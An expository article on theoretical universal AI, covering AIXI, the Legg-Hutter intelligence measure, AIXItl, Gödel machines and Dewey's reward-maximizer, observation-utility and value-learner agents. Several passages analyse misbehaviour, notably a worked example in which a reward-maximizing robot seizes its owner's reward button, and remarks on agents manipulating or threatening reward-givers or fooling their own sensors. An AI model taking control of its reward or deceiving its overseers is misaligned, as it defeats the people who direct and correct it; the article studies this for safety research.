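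With two steps left, the agent can use the result of the first pull to choose its second action. Pulling first is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.7. Pressing the button first and then pulling is worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3.

The agent will also pull a lever that probably doesn't work if it has enough time left to benefit from finding out. Swapping the two program lengths lowers the probability that the lever pays to 0.2. The button is then better for a single step. With five steps left, always pressing the button earns 2.5, but one test pull followed by the better option has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (4 × 0.5) = 2.6. AIXI needs no added randomness to explore, because its equation already includes the value of information. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on agents of this kind, makes the same point about Bayesian agents in general, which explore when exploring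 raises their expected reward.

### How far ahead to plan

Hutter regards the lifetime m as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. Making the lifetime infinite would remove this choice, but it can produce absurd behavior. Suppose an agent that works for n days in a row earns the right to n² days of holiday, and only holidays are rewarding. An agent that will live for 110 days should work for 10 and then rest for 100. If it repeatedly worked two days and rested four, it would get only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should postpone its holiday, so an immortal agent postpones it forever and receives no reward.

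A discount factor solves the mathematical problem but introduces its own time scale. Hutter also considers a horizon that grows with the agent's age, and remarks that people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead. He prefers to discount the reward at step k by 2^−K(k), which makes the agent more farsighted than any computable horizon would. *On the Computability of AIXI* uses the name AIXI for both the finite-lifetime version and the discounted version.

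### Hutter's case for optimality

Hutter calls an agent universally optimal if it can learn any learnable task and no other program learns in significantly fewer steps of interaction. His main claim in 2000 was that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He had no proof, and he admitted that it was hard even to say what a proof should establish.

A universal agent cannot do well in every environment. In Hutter's example, an agent chooses between two doors on the first step. One leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to hell, with a reward of 0 forever. In a second environment, the doors are swapped. Whichever door the agent picks, it does as badly as possible in one of the two environments.

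Even without traps, acting can require far more trials than predicting. If an agent is rewarded only for entering the right 20-bit code into a lock, it may have to try all 1,048,575 wrong codes first, because each failure rules out only one code. A predictor makes only about 20 serious mistakes on a sequence of similar complexity, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. No agent can avoid this problem, so Hutter does not consider it a flaw in AIXI.

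He did prove some weaker properties. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. The proof, which Hutter gives in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, is short. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments:

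V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) V(π, ν)

No policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. Every environment has a positive weight, so such a policy would have a higher average than AIXI, which has the highest average by definition.

The same argument limits how much another policy can gain over AIXI. In the lever problem with its original weights, a policy that earns 1 less than AIXI in the 3-bit environment can earn at most 4 more in the 5-bit environment, because the 3-bit environment has 4 times the weight of the 5-bit one.

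Pareto optimality is a weak standard, and Hutter treats it as a necessary condition. With one step left, pressing the button is also Pareto optimal, because it earns more than pulling the lever in the 5-bit environment.

Self-optimization is a more demanding property. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment in the class. The example of the two doors shows that no policy has this property for all computable environments. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, so is the Bayesian agent whose candidate environments are that class.

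The proof compares shortfalls, meaning the reward each policy loses relative to the optimum. The Bayesian agent has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average shortfall is no larger than that of the self-optimizing policy. Its shortfall in any single environment, multiplied by that environment's weight, can't exceed its weighted average shortfall. If the self-optimizing policy's shortfall per step shrinks to zero in every environment, the Bayesian agent's must too. The theorem covers repeated games, classification tasks and Markov decision processes in which the agent can recover from its mistakes. However, it concerns a separate agent for each class, whereas AIXI uses a single mixture over all computable environments.

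Hutter suggested judging AIXI itself by the number of wrong decisions it makes rather than the total reward it loses. This measure is less strict, since choosing the door to hell counts as a single error. He expected the share of wrong decisions to fall to zero in every environment of practical interest. He later offered a prize of 100 to 500 euros for bounds on how well AIXI performs within a finite time.

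According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers including Hutter have since disputed how much this case shows, because some universal priors make AIXI too pessimistic to ever try anything new.

### The Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence

Hutter's early work also ranked agents. One agent counted as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ was at least as high after every possible history. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter developed this ranking into a single score. They had surveyed informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into the ability to do well in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

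Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^−K(ν) V(π, ν)

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of policy π. The sum covers all computable environments ν, V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in ν, and 2^−K(ν) gives simple environments more weight. The total reward in each environment has to stay within a fixed bound, since otherwise one environment with huge rewards could dominate the score.

In the lever problem with one step left, pulling the lever scores 1/8 × 1 + 1/32 × 0 = 0.125, while pressing the button scores (1/8 + 1/32) × 0.5, or about 0.078.

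AIXI gets the highest possible score because it is defined to maximize this same weighted sum. Whether it is the most intelligent agent therefore depends on whether the measure captures intelligence. Hutter acknowledges this, writing that proving his ranking reliable would also prove AIXI universally optimal.

The weights are the most debatable part of the measure. If the two program lengths in the lever problem are swapped, pulling scores only 0.031 and pressing the button scores higher, although neither policy has changed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Ockham's razor used to justify the weights. The choice of universal machine also matters because it affects program lengths, and a ten-bit difference in length changes a program's weight by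 a factor of about a thousand.

The score is also hard to use as a test because a computer can only approach it in the limit (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*).

### AIXItl: a version that a computer could run

AIXI minimizes the number of interactions it needs, regardless of how much time it spends computing. Hutter illustrates this with RSA encryption, which multiplies two large primes to make a public key and can be broken by anyone who knows the primes. AIXI can break it easily because a very short program can find the primes by trying every possible factor, and the equation includes no penalty for the program's extremely long running time.

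AIXItl, which Hutter writes with t and l as indices, is a computable variant of AIXI that limits program length to l and computing time per step to t. Hutter rejects simply leaving environment programs that are too long or too slow out of the AIXI equation, because the resulting agent provably beats only agents that plan by brute force. Such agents can perform poorly. For example, a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

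AIXItl instead searches for a good agent program. At each step, every candidate program outputs an action and a rating, which is its estimate of the reward it can expect from then on. AIXItl takes the action from the program with the highest rating. A bad program could be selected by giving itself an inflated rating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that their ratings never exceed their true expected reward under ξ.

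No program can compute that expected reward exactly, but a program can prove a lower bound on it. Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, so adding another environment program to the sum never lowers the total, and he leaves the weights unscaled. A program that has examined only the 3-bit lever environment can therefore guarantee a value of at least 1/8 for one pull. As it examines more environments, it can prove higher bounds.

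AIXItl works as follows:

1. Before the first step, it generates every string of up to L bits and checks whether the string is a valid proof that some program never overrates itself.
2. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof and discards those longer than l bits.
3. At each step, it gives the history to all the remaining programs and runs each one for at most t units of time. A program that doesn't finish gets a rating of 0.
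4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating, receives the next percept and repeats the previous step.

Hutter's first paper gives a set-up time on the order of L × 2^L. The later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives L² × 2^L, because checking a single proof takes about L² units of time. After that, each step takes time on the order of t × 2^l. If l is just 100 bits, there can be about 10³⁰ programs to run. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action. The set-up would take even longer, since a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

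Hutter proved that AIXItl is at least as good as any program that stays within the limits l and t and has a proof, no longer than L, that its ratings are honest. "At least as good" means that AIXItl's rating is at least as high after every history. If a program within these limits could outperform people and justify its choices, AIXItl would match it but need vastly more computing time.

The guarantee has several exceptions. A program might act well without being able to justify a high rating in the time allowed, or it might rate itself honestly without having a short enough proof that it does. The winning program can also change from step to step, so each winner has to continue what another began. Hutter compares this to taking over a stranger's chess game halfway through. Later approximations of AIXI drop the proofs and the claim to universality, and have learned small games such as tic-tac-toe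 and a version of Pac-Man.

### What AIXI assumes

AIXI assumes only that its environment follows some computable probability distribution. Hutter thinks modern physics supports this assumption for the relevant parts of the real world. If the assumption is false, the true environment has no weight in the mixture, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains an exact copy of it. Hutter describes AIXI with a finite lifetime as limit-computable, meaning that a program could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled.

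AIXI also assumes that its memory and program stay intact. In Hutter's formal model, the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that share only the tapes for actions and percepts. Each has a work tape that the other cannot read or change. A robot lacks this protection, and Hutter points out that it may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, before it can learn that batteries need charging. He concludes that a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive long enough to learn.

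AIXI receives its goal from outside, as a reward number in each percept. Hutter saw early on that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise this number by manipulating or threatening the people who supply it. The rest of the model does not depend on reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function on whole histories, so that percepts can consist of observations alone. An optimal policy then exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if a robot's utility rises toward 1 the longer it waits before docking, but is 0 if it never docks, then for every plan to dock there is a better plan to dock one step later.

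## Gödel machines: an agent that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite is useful

AIXItl spends a huge amount of time searching for proofs, but it can never improve the way it searches. Similarly, a Q-learner revises its table of values but not its update rule. In both cases a person has to invent a better method and show that it works. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed leaving both jobs to the machine. A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can express statements about its own proofs.

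### A problem solver and a proof searcher

The initial software, p, has two parts that share one computer. The problem solver interacts with the environment. It can be a Q-learner, AIXItl or any other program, and it doesn't have to perform well. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program, which Schmidhuber calls a switchprog, together with a proof that running it would be useful.

The machine's clock counts cycles, each long enough for one elementary operation of the hardware. AIXI's clock counts exchanges with the environment, so AIXI can compute for any length of time between two actions at no cost. A Gödel machine has a single life of T cycles, and the world does not wait while it computes. Its usual goal is the expected sum of rewards from the present cycle to the end of its life:

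u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the entire content of the machine's memory and Env is the state of the environment. A robot that could earn a reward every thousand cycles might miss a thousand rewards during a million cycles of proof search. The designer can choose a different utility function, such as worst-case reward or reward per unit of time, as long as it is formally defined.

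### What the axioms describe

The proof searcher can reason only about things its axioms describe. The initial software contains six kinds:

- Hardware axioms specify how memory changes from one cycle to the next. For example, the number that stores the address of the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms give the cost of each computation and each physical action, and the value of each input. One of Schmidhuber's examples adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1.
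- Environment axioms restrict how the world can respond. They can be as weak as AIXI's assumption that the environment follows some computable distribution, or strong enough to make the world completely predictable.
- Standard axioms of arithmetic, probability and string manipulation let the machine derive predictions from the rest.
- Initial-state axioms describe the content of memory at the first cycle, including p itself.
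- Utility axioms define u.

A program can contain its own description without needing an endless series of descriptions inside descriptions. This English instruction shows how: Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the whole of it, including the quotation. The quoted words describe only the unquoted ones, and writing them a second time in quotation marks reproduces the quotation.

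Programs can use the same trick to print their own code. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces the trick to Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem and compares it to John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, which consist of a working machine and a tape that describes it. The Gödel machine needs only a rule for reconstructing its initial memory, which it can use to produce a particular fact, such as "bits 7 to 9 were 010 at the first cycle", when a proof requires it.

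### Six instructions for writing proofs

The simplest way to find a proof is to list all possible proofs in order of length, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The Gödel machine instead tests proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs. A very long proof may be repetitive enough for a short program to generate it. A proof technique can do any calculation it likes in a scratch area of memory, but it can build and use a proof only through six instructions:

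| Instruction | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| get-axiom(n) | Adds the nth axiom to the proof |
| apply-rule(k, m, n) | Applies the kth rule of inference to the mth and nth theorems and adds the result |
| delete-theorem(m) | Deletes the mth theorem to free memory |
| set-switchprog(m, n) | Makes bits m to n of the scratch area the proposed rewrite |
| check() | Tests whether the last theorem justifies the rewrite and, if it does, starts the rewrite |
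| state2theorem(m, n) | Turns the present content of bits m to n of memory into a theorem |

A typical rule of inference takes "A" and "if A, then B" and yields "B". If the rule doesn't apply to the two theorems it is given, the machine stops the proof technique. No instruction can add an invalid line, so the machine never has to check a finished proof.

The state2theorem instruction turns observations into theorems that the machine can use in its proofs. The machine can use it to record a sensor reading, or to run a program and record the output instead of deriving it. Each of these theorems includes a time, because reading memory is not instantaneous. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at cycle 7,770,000 and obtains a theorem about the content of four bits at cycle 7,775,555. Some parts of memory, such as the address of the next instruction, change while the machine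 is reading them. The instruction therefore first checks whether the bits might change, and adds no theorem if they might. The machine can sometimes work out the values of such bits by analyzing its code.

### The target theorem

The proof searcher's goal is a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1, the machine runs the proposed rewrite. If it is 0, the machine keeps running p, which searches for other rewrites. The two sides of the inequality are otherwise identical, so the theorem states that switching at time t₁ has higher utility than continuing to run p.

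The time t₁ has to be slightly in the future, because the machine needs time to recognize what it has proved. The check() instruction works as follows:

1. It confirms that the last theorem in the proof is a target theorem.
2. It works out whether there is enough time to set the switchbit before t₁. If there isn't, nothing happens and the search continues.
3. It sets the switchbit to 1 and waits until t₁ has passed.
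4. It hands control to the rewrite.

Suppose the machine completes a proof at cycle 4,000,000 and needs 2,000 cycles to check it. The rewrite goes ahead if t₁ is 4,010,000, but if t₁ is 4,001,000, the proof has come too late and the machine needs another proof with a later t₁. Once the rewrite has control, it can overwrite everything except the memory that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the inputs. It can replace the proof searcher, the axioms and the check() instruction.

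### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses the worry that a machine that accepts the first improvement it finds might get stuck with a mediocre one. The theorem assumes that the utility function is formally defined and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine runs a rewrite because it has proved a target theorem, switching has higher utility than waiting for another rewrite that the searcher might find later.

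The proof is short. If the switchbit stays at 0, the machine keeps searching, so the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the benefit of every rewrite it would find later, along with the utility lost to the delay. If waiting were at least as good as rewriting now, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

Consider a machine with 1,000 hours left that earns 1 unit of reward per hour. It has found a rewrite that would double this rate but delete the proof searcher. If it keeps searching, it will find a rewrite that triples the rate. The best choice depends on how long that would take:

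- If the search takes another 100 hours, waiting earns 100 + 900 × 3 = 2,800, while switching now earns 2,000. The target theorem is false, so the machine waits.
- If the search takes another 600 hours, waiting earns 600 + 400 × 3 = 1,800. The target theorem is true, and the machine switches if it can prove this.

If the rewrite kept the proof searcher, the machine could have both improvements. With a 100-hour search, it would earn 100 × 2 + 900 × 3 = 2,900, so it should switch at once.

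"Globally optimal" therefore has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite only with what this searcher would go on to find, and a different searcher might have found a much better one. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that any rewrite will happen. If a Gödel machine never proves a target theorem, it keeps running its original problem solver, slowed down by the fruitless search.

The theorem also requires the axioms to be true of the machine and its environment, not just consistent. If consistent hardware axioms describe a processor that always adds correctly, but the real one sometimes doesn't, the machine can validly prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber acknowledges that all physical hardware makes errors. He suggests a version in which theorems hold only with a certain probability, and considers this perhaps the most realistic approach.

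People often asked Schmidhuber what would stop a later rewrite from ruining the machine. He answered that utility is counted over the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that the first rewrite is useful must take into account all the later rewrites it leads to. He concludes that the machine doesn't need separate levels for learning, learning to learn and so on, because one proof covers every level. However, such a proof may require the machine to assume that whatever its successor proves is true, and a theorem by the logician Martin Löb makes that assumption hard to justify.

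### The initial proof search

The machine needs a way to search for proofs before its first rewrite. Schmidhuber adapts Leonid Levin's universal search, which divides time among all possible programs, giving more to shorter ones. Each proof technique w starts with a probability P(w). If the programming language has K instructions, a technique with l instructions can have probability K^−l.

The search proceeds in phases. Phase i includes every technique w whose probability P(w) is at least 2^−i. The machine runs each technique for up to 2^i × P(w) cycles, then undoes that technique's effects on the scratch area. A technique with twice the probability of another gets twice as much time.

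Suppose a technique has probability 1/1,024 and needs 1,000 cycles to prove a target theorem. Its allotment doubles with each phase, from one cycle in phase 10 to 1,024 in phase 20, when it completes the proof. Phase i takes at most 2^i cycles because the probabilities add up to at most 1. All 20 phases therefore take at most about 2.1 million cycles, roughly 2,100 times as many as the successful technique needed. If the same technique needed a million cycles for a harder theorem, it would succeed in phase 30, and the search would again take at most about 2,100 times as many cycles as the technique needed.

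In general, if a technique needs f(k) cycles to solve a problem of difficulty k, the search needs at most a constant times f(k) / P(w). Because 1/P(w) doesn't depend on k, this bound is written O(f(k)), a notation that omits constant factors. But 1/P(w) can be enormous. A technique of 100 instructions from a language of 64 has a probability of about 10^−181, so even if it finished in one cycle, the search would need about 10^181 cycles to reach it, far more than any computer could run.

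The machine can shorten later searches by reusing what worked. Schmidhuber had already developed a method that saves each successful program and then spends half of its search time on programs that begin with the most recently saved one. The method was tested on Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that it solved the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves, and that experience with earlier tasks made the search 1,000 times faster. The experiment did not involve proofs about the method's own code, so it is evidence for only one component of a Gödel machine.

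### Two proofs that should be easy

Schmidhuber argues that a machine can often prove that a rewrite is useful without calculating how useful. Suppose it has a trillion cycles left and could use 10,000 of them to make a subroutine of its proof searcher twice as fast. The faster searcher would go through the same proofs in the same order, but sooner. The machine therefore only has to prove that the change will save more than 10,000 cycles, without predicting its total reward under either option.

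His other example is a machine whose initial problem solver is AIXItl. AIXItl has to finish its set-up before it acts, which means checking about 10³⁰ strings even if it only considers proofs of up to 100 bits. Suppose the environment contains a lever that gives a reward of 1 for every press. A machine with a trillion cycles left would run out of cycles during the set-up without earning anything. If the axioms describe the lever, a short proof shows that it is better to abandon the set-up and start pressing. A machine that found this proof within a million cycles could spend almost all its remaining cycles collecting rewards.

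Both examples depend on helpful axioms. Without an axiom about the lever, the machine would have to learn about the lever from observations and then prove something about future rewards. Schmidhuber says that people usually can't tell in advance whether a provable improvement exists. He also leaves open which theorems a designer should add to the axioms so that a practical machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch.

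### What the machine can change

The smallest changes leave most of the software as it was. The machine might give the problem solver a larger share of computing time, or try proofs in a different order. It might rewrite only the problem solver, for instance to make it carry out experiments. As with AIXI, there is no need for a special rule for exploration. The machine can also add theorems to its axioms so that it doesn't have to prove them again.

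Limited changes are often easier to justify than complete ones. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent has no time to find the best route, but it should be able to prove that leaving now is better than going hungry, and it can postpone every other decision. The example uses a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, which lets the machine make any change that it can prove will do no harm.

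The machine can also extend its hardware. If it will run for 100 years, it might prove that it should spend the first 10 building a faster computer. Assuming it receives no reward during those years, its total reward increases if the new computer raises its yearly reward by more than a ninth.

The machine can also change its utility function and target theorem, but only if it can prove that the new version is better according to the old one. It cannot adopt a bogus function that assigns huge rewards, because it evaluates the change with its present function, which does not count imaginary rewards. It could adopt a function that ranks options in the same order as the present one but takes less time to evaluate. This rule protects the definition of the goal but not the reward signal that the definition refers to. If the goal is to maximize the reward input, and the machine can prove that manipulating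 the source of that input would increase it, the rule gives the machine a reason to do so.

In some environments the best change is to become simpler. If the machine gets the most reward by repeating one action as fast as possible forever, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. It can then no longer improve itself, but no further improvement would be worth the time.

### Improvements the machine has to ignore

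Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. If one such statement is that a certain rewrite is useful, the Gödel machine has to ignore that rewrite, even if it has unlimited time. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves a target theorem. A real machine also misses any improvement whose proof is too long for its memory or its remaining lifetime.

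A theorem by Henry Gordon Rice implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program's input-output behavior has a given nontrivial property. But a Gödel machine only needs a proof about one rewrite and the limited number of events in its life, not a way to judge every program on infinitely many inputs. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) similarly shows that no test can reliably certify improvements while also guaranteeing progress across an unbounded range of programs, but that a designer can recover such guarantees in bounded settings.

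Self-modification doesn't let a Gödel machine compute anything a Turing machine can't, either. Schmidhuber explains that any ordinary computer becomes a Gödel machine when loaded with the right software. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes a proof that a rewrite raises utility from a proof that the agent can solve tasks beyond its available resources.

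Schmidhuber argues that these restrictions shouldn't worry anyone, because if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, people can't do much either. This is the weakest part of his case, because people often make improvements that they can't prove are useful. An engineer will adopt a new learning algorithm because it won 95 of 100 trials, and Schmidhuber's own self-modifying learners of the 1990s kept changes that had measurably raised their reward.

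A Gödel machine can use the results of trials, because state2theorem can record them and the axioms include probability theory. But it still has to prove from those results that switching is better than searching further, which requires axioms strong enough to connect past trials with future rewards. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs hard to obtain for learning systems with noisy test results, and accept statistical evidence instead.

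### Comparison with AIXItl

AIXItl and the Gödel machine both rely on proofs about programs, but AIXItl's proof searcher cannot change, so nothing it discovers can speed up the search. The efficiency guarantees of AIXItl and universal search omit constant factors, and Schmidhuber puts the typical slowdown from such factors at far more than 10^1000. The Gödel machine's utility function counts every computing cycle, so the machine can reduce these factors wherever it can prove that a reduction helps.

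A Gödel machine also needs to prove only what matters for its own goal. Another algorithm, which Hutter designed for well-defined problems such as factoring, has to prove more because it looks for programs that provably work on all inputs. To factor a single number, it searches for a program that provably factors every number. Apart from a fixed amount of extra time, it is almost as fast as the best such program, but *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* warns that this extra time may be huge.

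AIXItl requires enormous computation, but it has a stronger guarantee than the Gödel machine. Hutter's guarantee compares AIXItl with a whole class of other programs from the first action on. The Gödel machine's theorem guarantees nothing about performance until the machine has found a proof, and even then it only compares rewriting itself now with waiting. A designer can install AIXItl as the initial problem solver and let the proof searcher look for something better, although the two would then have to share computing time.

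### Attempts to build one

Nobody appears to have built a complete Gödel machine. The most serious attempt came from Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, where Bas Steunebrink developed a programming system called Sleight. He described it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A running Sleight program can inspect and modify its own code and variables and those of other programs. It can break itself this way, but it cannot crash the virtual machine that runs it.

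Steunebrink's design had a problem solver, a proof searcher and a scheduler that divided time between them, and the proof searcher could rewrite all three. Sleight split the computer's work into tiny blocks and allowed an interruption between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop, a program had about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself. Steunebrink considered this a solution to the problem of self-inspection at any moment.

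In 2013 he was still encoding a formal description of how Sleight runs programs, inside a program running in Sleight. A proof searcher would need this description to reason about its own code. He did not know how well existing theorem provers would work on running code that had limited resources and contained the prover itself. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Automated theorem provers have become far more powerful since then, but they still need true axioms about the machine and its environment.

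Schmidhuber (2026) writes in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* that cheaper computing has made self-improving software practical. But Zhang and colleagues find that developers of the practical systems have replaced the formal guarantees of his 2003 Gödel machine with statistical estimates and test scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which borrows the name for one such system, calls the original a "theoretical alternative".

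## Implemented agents: an agent that is part of the physical world

A Gödel machine's proofs about its own software hold only as long as its hardware behaves as the axioms describe. If a technician swaps a memory chip, the machine may end up running a program that its proofs do not cover. In 2011, researchers began to include such interference in their models. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, points to three papers that applied the mathematics of rational agents to powerful machines at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, AGI-11. One was Dewey's "Learning What to Value". Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote the other two, and a year later they proposed a more general model.

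### A rule and the object that carries it out

Dewey starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's prediction that very intelligent machines would repeatedly improve themselves. How well people fared afterwards would depend on those machines' goals. A theory of such machines therefore has to cover physical objects as well as rules for choosing actions.

An agent function differs from its implementation as addition differs from a pocket calculator that implements it. Dropping the calculator in a bath makes it give wrong answers or none, but does not change addition. Similarly, AIXI's equation assigns an action to every history, including one in which the agent's processor has melted, but a robot built to follow that equation would stop following it once its processor melted. The robot's designers cannot rule out such accidents because they do not fully control its environment, which contains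 weather, other machines and people.

### Predicting one's own decisions

AIXI's equation has a maximum at every future step, so it takes for granted that the agent will still be there to choose the best action. Dewey keeps only the maximum over the present action. The agent predicts everything that comes later, including its own decisions. For an agent that maximizes reward, the formula becomes:

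a_k = arg max_a Σ_{h_m} [ r_k + … + r_m ] P(h_m | ha)

Here h is the history so far, a is a possible action at step k, and h_m is a complete history up to the final step, m. The sum covers all complete histories. P(h_m | ha) is the probability of the complete history h_m if the agent takes action a after history h.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each room it cleans. It can clean ten rooms today if it takes a shortcut through a workshop, and nine if it goes around. The technicians in the workshop reprogram one in five of the robots they find there to fetch tools instead. AIXI's way of planning favors the shortcut, because it assumes that the robot will go on choosing to clean. With Dewey's formula, the shortcut is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 rooms, so the robot goes around.

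This method needs accurate predictions of the robot's own behavior. A robot that wrongly expects to stop working at noon will reject plans that it would have finished. Dewey leaves P unspecified, so his formula shows where self-prediction enters the decision but not how to make the prediction.

### The reward maximizer

Suppose the robot has 100 steps left and needs 10 steps to clean a room. Its owner wants the floors either vacuumed or mopped, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the owner wanting them vacuumed. The owner presses a button once for every room cleaned the right way, and each press gives the robot a reward of 1.

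The robot can ask the owner which method to use or try to take the button. Each takes ten steps. The attempt to take the button succeeds half the time. If it succeeds, the robot can press the button at each of the remaining 90 steps. If it fails, the owner switches the robot off.

Vacuuming ten rooms has an expected reward of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and mopping them has an expected reward of 4. A robot that asks first has time for only nine rooms, but it cleans them all correctly and gets a reward of 9. The reward maximizer takes the button, because that has an expected reward of 0.5 × 90 = 45.

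A clumsier robot would behave better. If it had only a 5% chance of getting the button, the attempt would be worth 4.5, so it would ask and then clean as told. It would try for the button only if its chance of success were above 10%. Both robots have the same goal, so good behavior from the clumsy one is poor evidence of how the skilled one will behave.

Dewey's main objection to reinforcement learning is that the agent's goal is still to maximize expected reward, even when designers arrange the rewards so that doing its job is the best way to earn them. People want clean floors rather than button presses, so a sufficiently capable agent will often pursue aims that conflict with theirs. Dewey concludes that reinforcement learning is unsuited to a general intelligence in the real world.

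The argument is sound for an agent that chooses by the formula, knows that it can take the button and has a good enough chance of success. Whether a system trained on reward would choose by that formula is disputed. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* raises the separate worry that reward maximizers may be unable to protect or improve their own hardware because they do not model themselves. This applies to AIXI, but less clearly to an agent that predicts its own decisions, because it has a reason to stay out of the workshop.

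### The observation-utility maximizer

Dewey's second formula replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function U on complete histories, which the designers write in advance:

a_k = arg max_a Σ_{h_m} U(h_m) P(h_m | ha)

Suppose U counts the rooms that the robot has vacuumed, according to its history. Vacuuming ten rooms is now worth 10 and taking the button is worth 0. The robot may predict that the button would bring it a stream of rewards, but those rewards do not appear in the formula.

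This robot has a different fault, which is that it vacuums the floors even if the owner wants them mopped. It has no reason to ask first, since asking would only mean vacuuming one fewer room. The designers could write a function that depended on the owner's answer, but they would have to foresee the question. The robot also knows about the rooms only through its observations, so it might score well by fooling its own sensors. Ring and Orseau study this possibility with an imaginary device they call a delusion box.

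Utility functions on histories must also account for histories that end early, a problem that *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* addresses for AIXI. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture print percepts for a while and then stop, and researchers sometimes interpret the probability of this as the agent's chance of death. If the goal is total reward, a dead agent earns nothing more, but a general utility function needs an explicit value for every unfinished history.

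### The value learner

Dewey's own proposal is an agent that starts out uncertain about its utility function. The designers supply a set of candidate functions and a rule, P(U | h_m), for how probable each candidate is given a complete history. The agent maximizes the average:

a_k = arg max_a Σ_{h_m} P(h_m | ha) Σ_U U(h_m) P(U | h_m)

In the example, one candidate counts vacuumed rooms and the other counts mopped rooms. The rule starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and moves to certainty when the owner answers the question. Vacuuming without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while asking and then doing as told is worth 9. Taking the button is worth nothing, because no floor gets cleaned. These are the values of the four plans under each formula:

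| Plan | Reward maximizer | Observation-utility maximizer | Value learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum ten rooms | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Mop ten rooms | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Ask, then clean nine rooms as told | 9 | 5.4 | 9 |
| Take the button | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The reward maximizer and the value learner differ only on whether to take control of the button. They differ because the reward maximizer's goal is the button press itself, while the value learner treats the owner's approval as evidence about the goal.

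The formula evaluates each future using the probabilities the agent would assign to the possible goals in that future. If the robot used its present probabilities throughout, mopping nine rooms on the owner's instructions would be worth only 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, and vacuuming nine on instructions would be worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. Asking would then be worth 0.6 × 5.4 + 0.4 × 3.6 = 4.68, less than the 6 for vacuuming at once, so the robot would never ask. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* makes the same point with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who may be at home or at work.

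The post also shows that a value learner is mathematically a special case of an observation-utility maximizer. The inner sum depends only on the complete history, so it is itself a utility function:

U′(h_m) = Σ_U U(h_m) P(U | h_m)

In the example, U′ assigns 9 to a history in which the owner says "mop" and the robot mops nine rooms, and 0 to one in which it vacuums them instead. The designers have still fixed a utility function in advance, but it is easier to write because they can describe what counts as evidence about the goal without knowing the goal itself.

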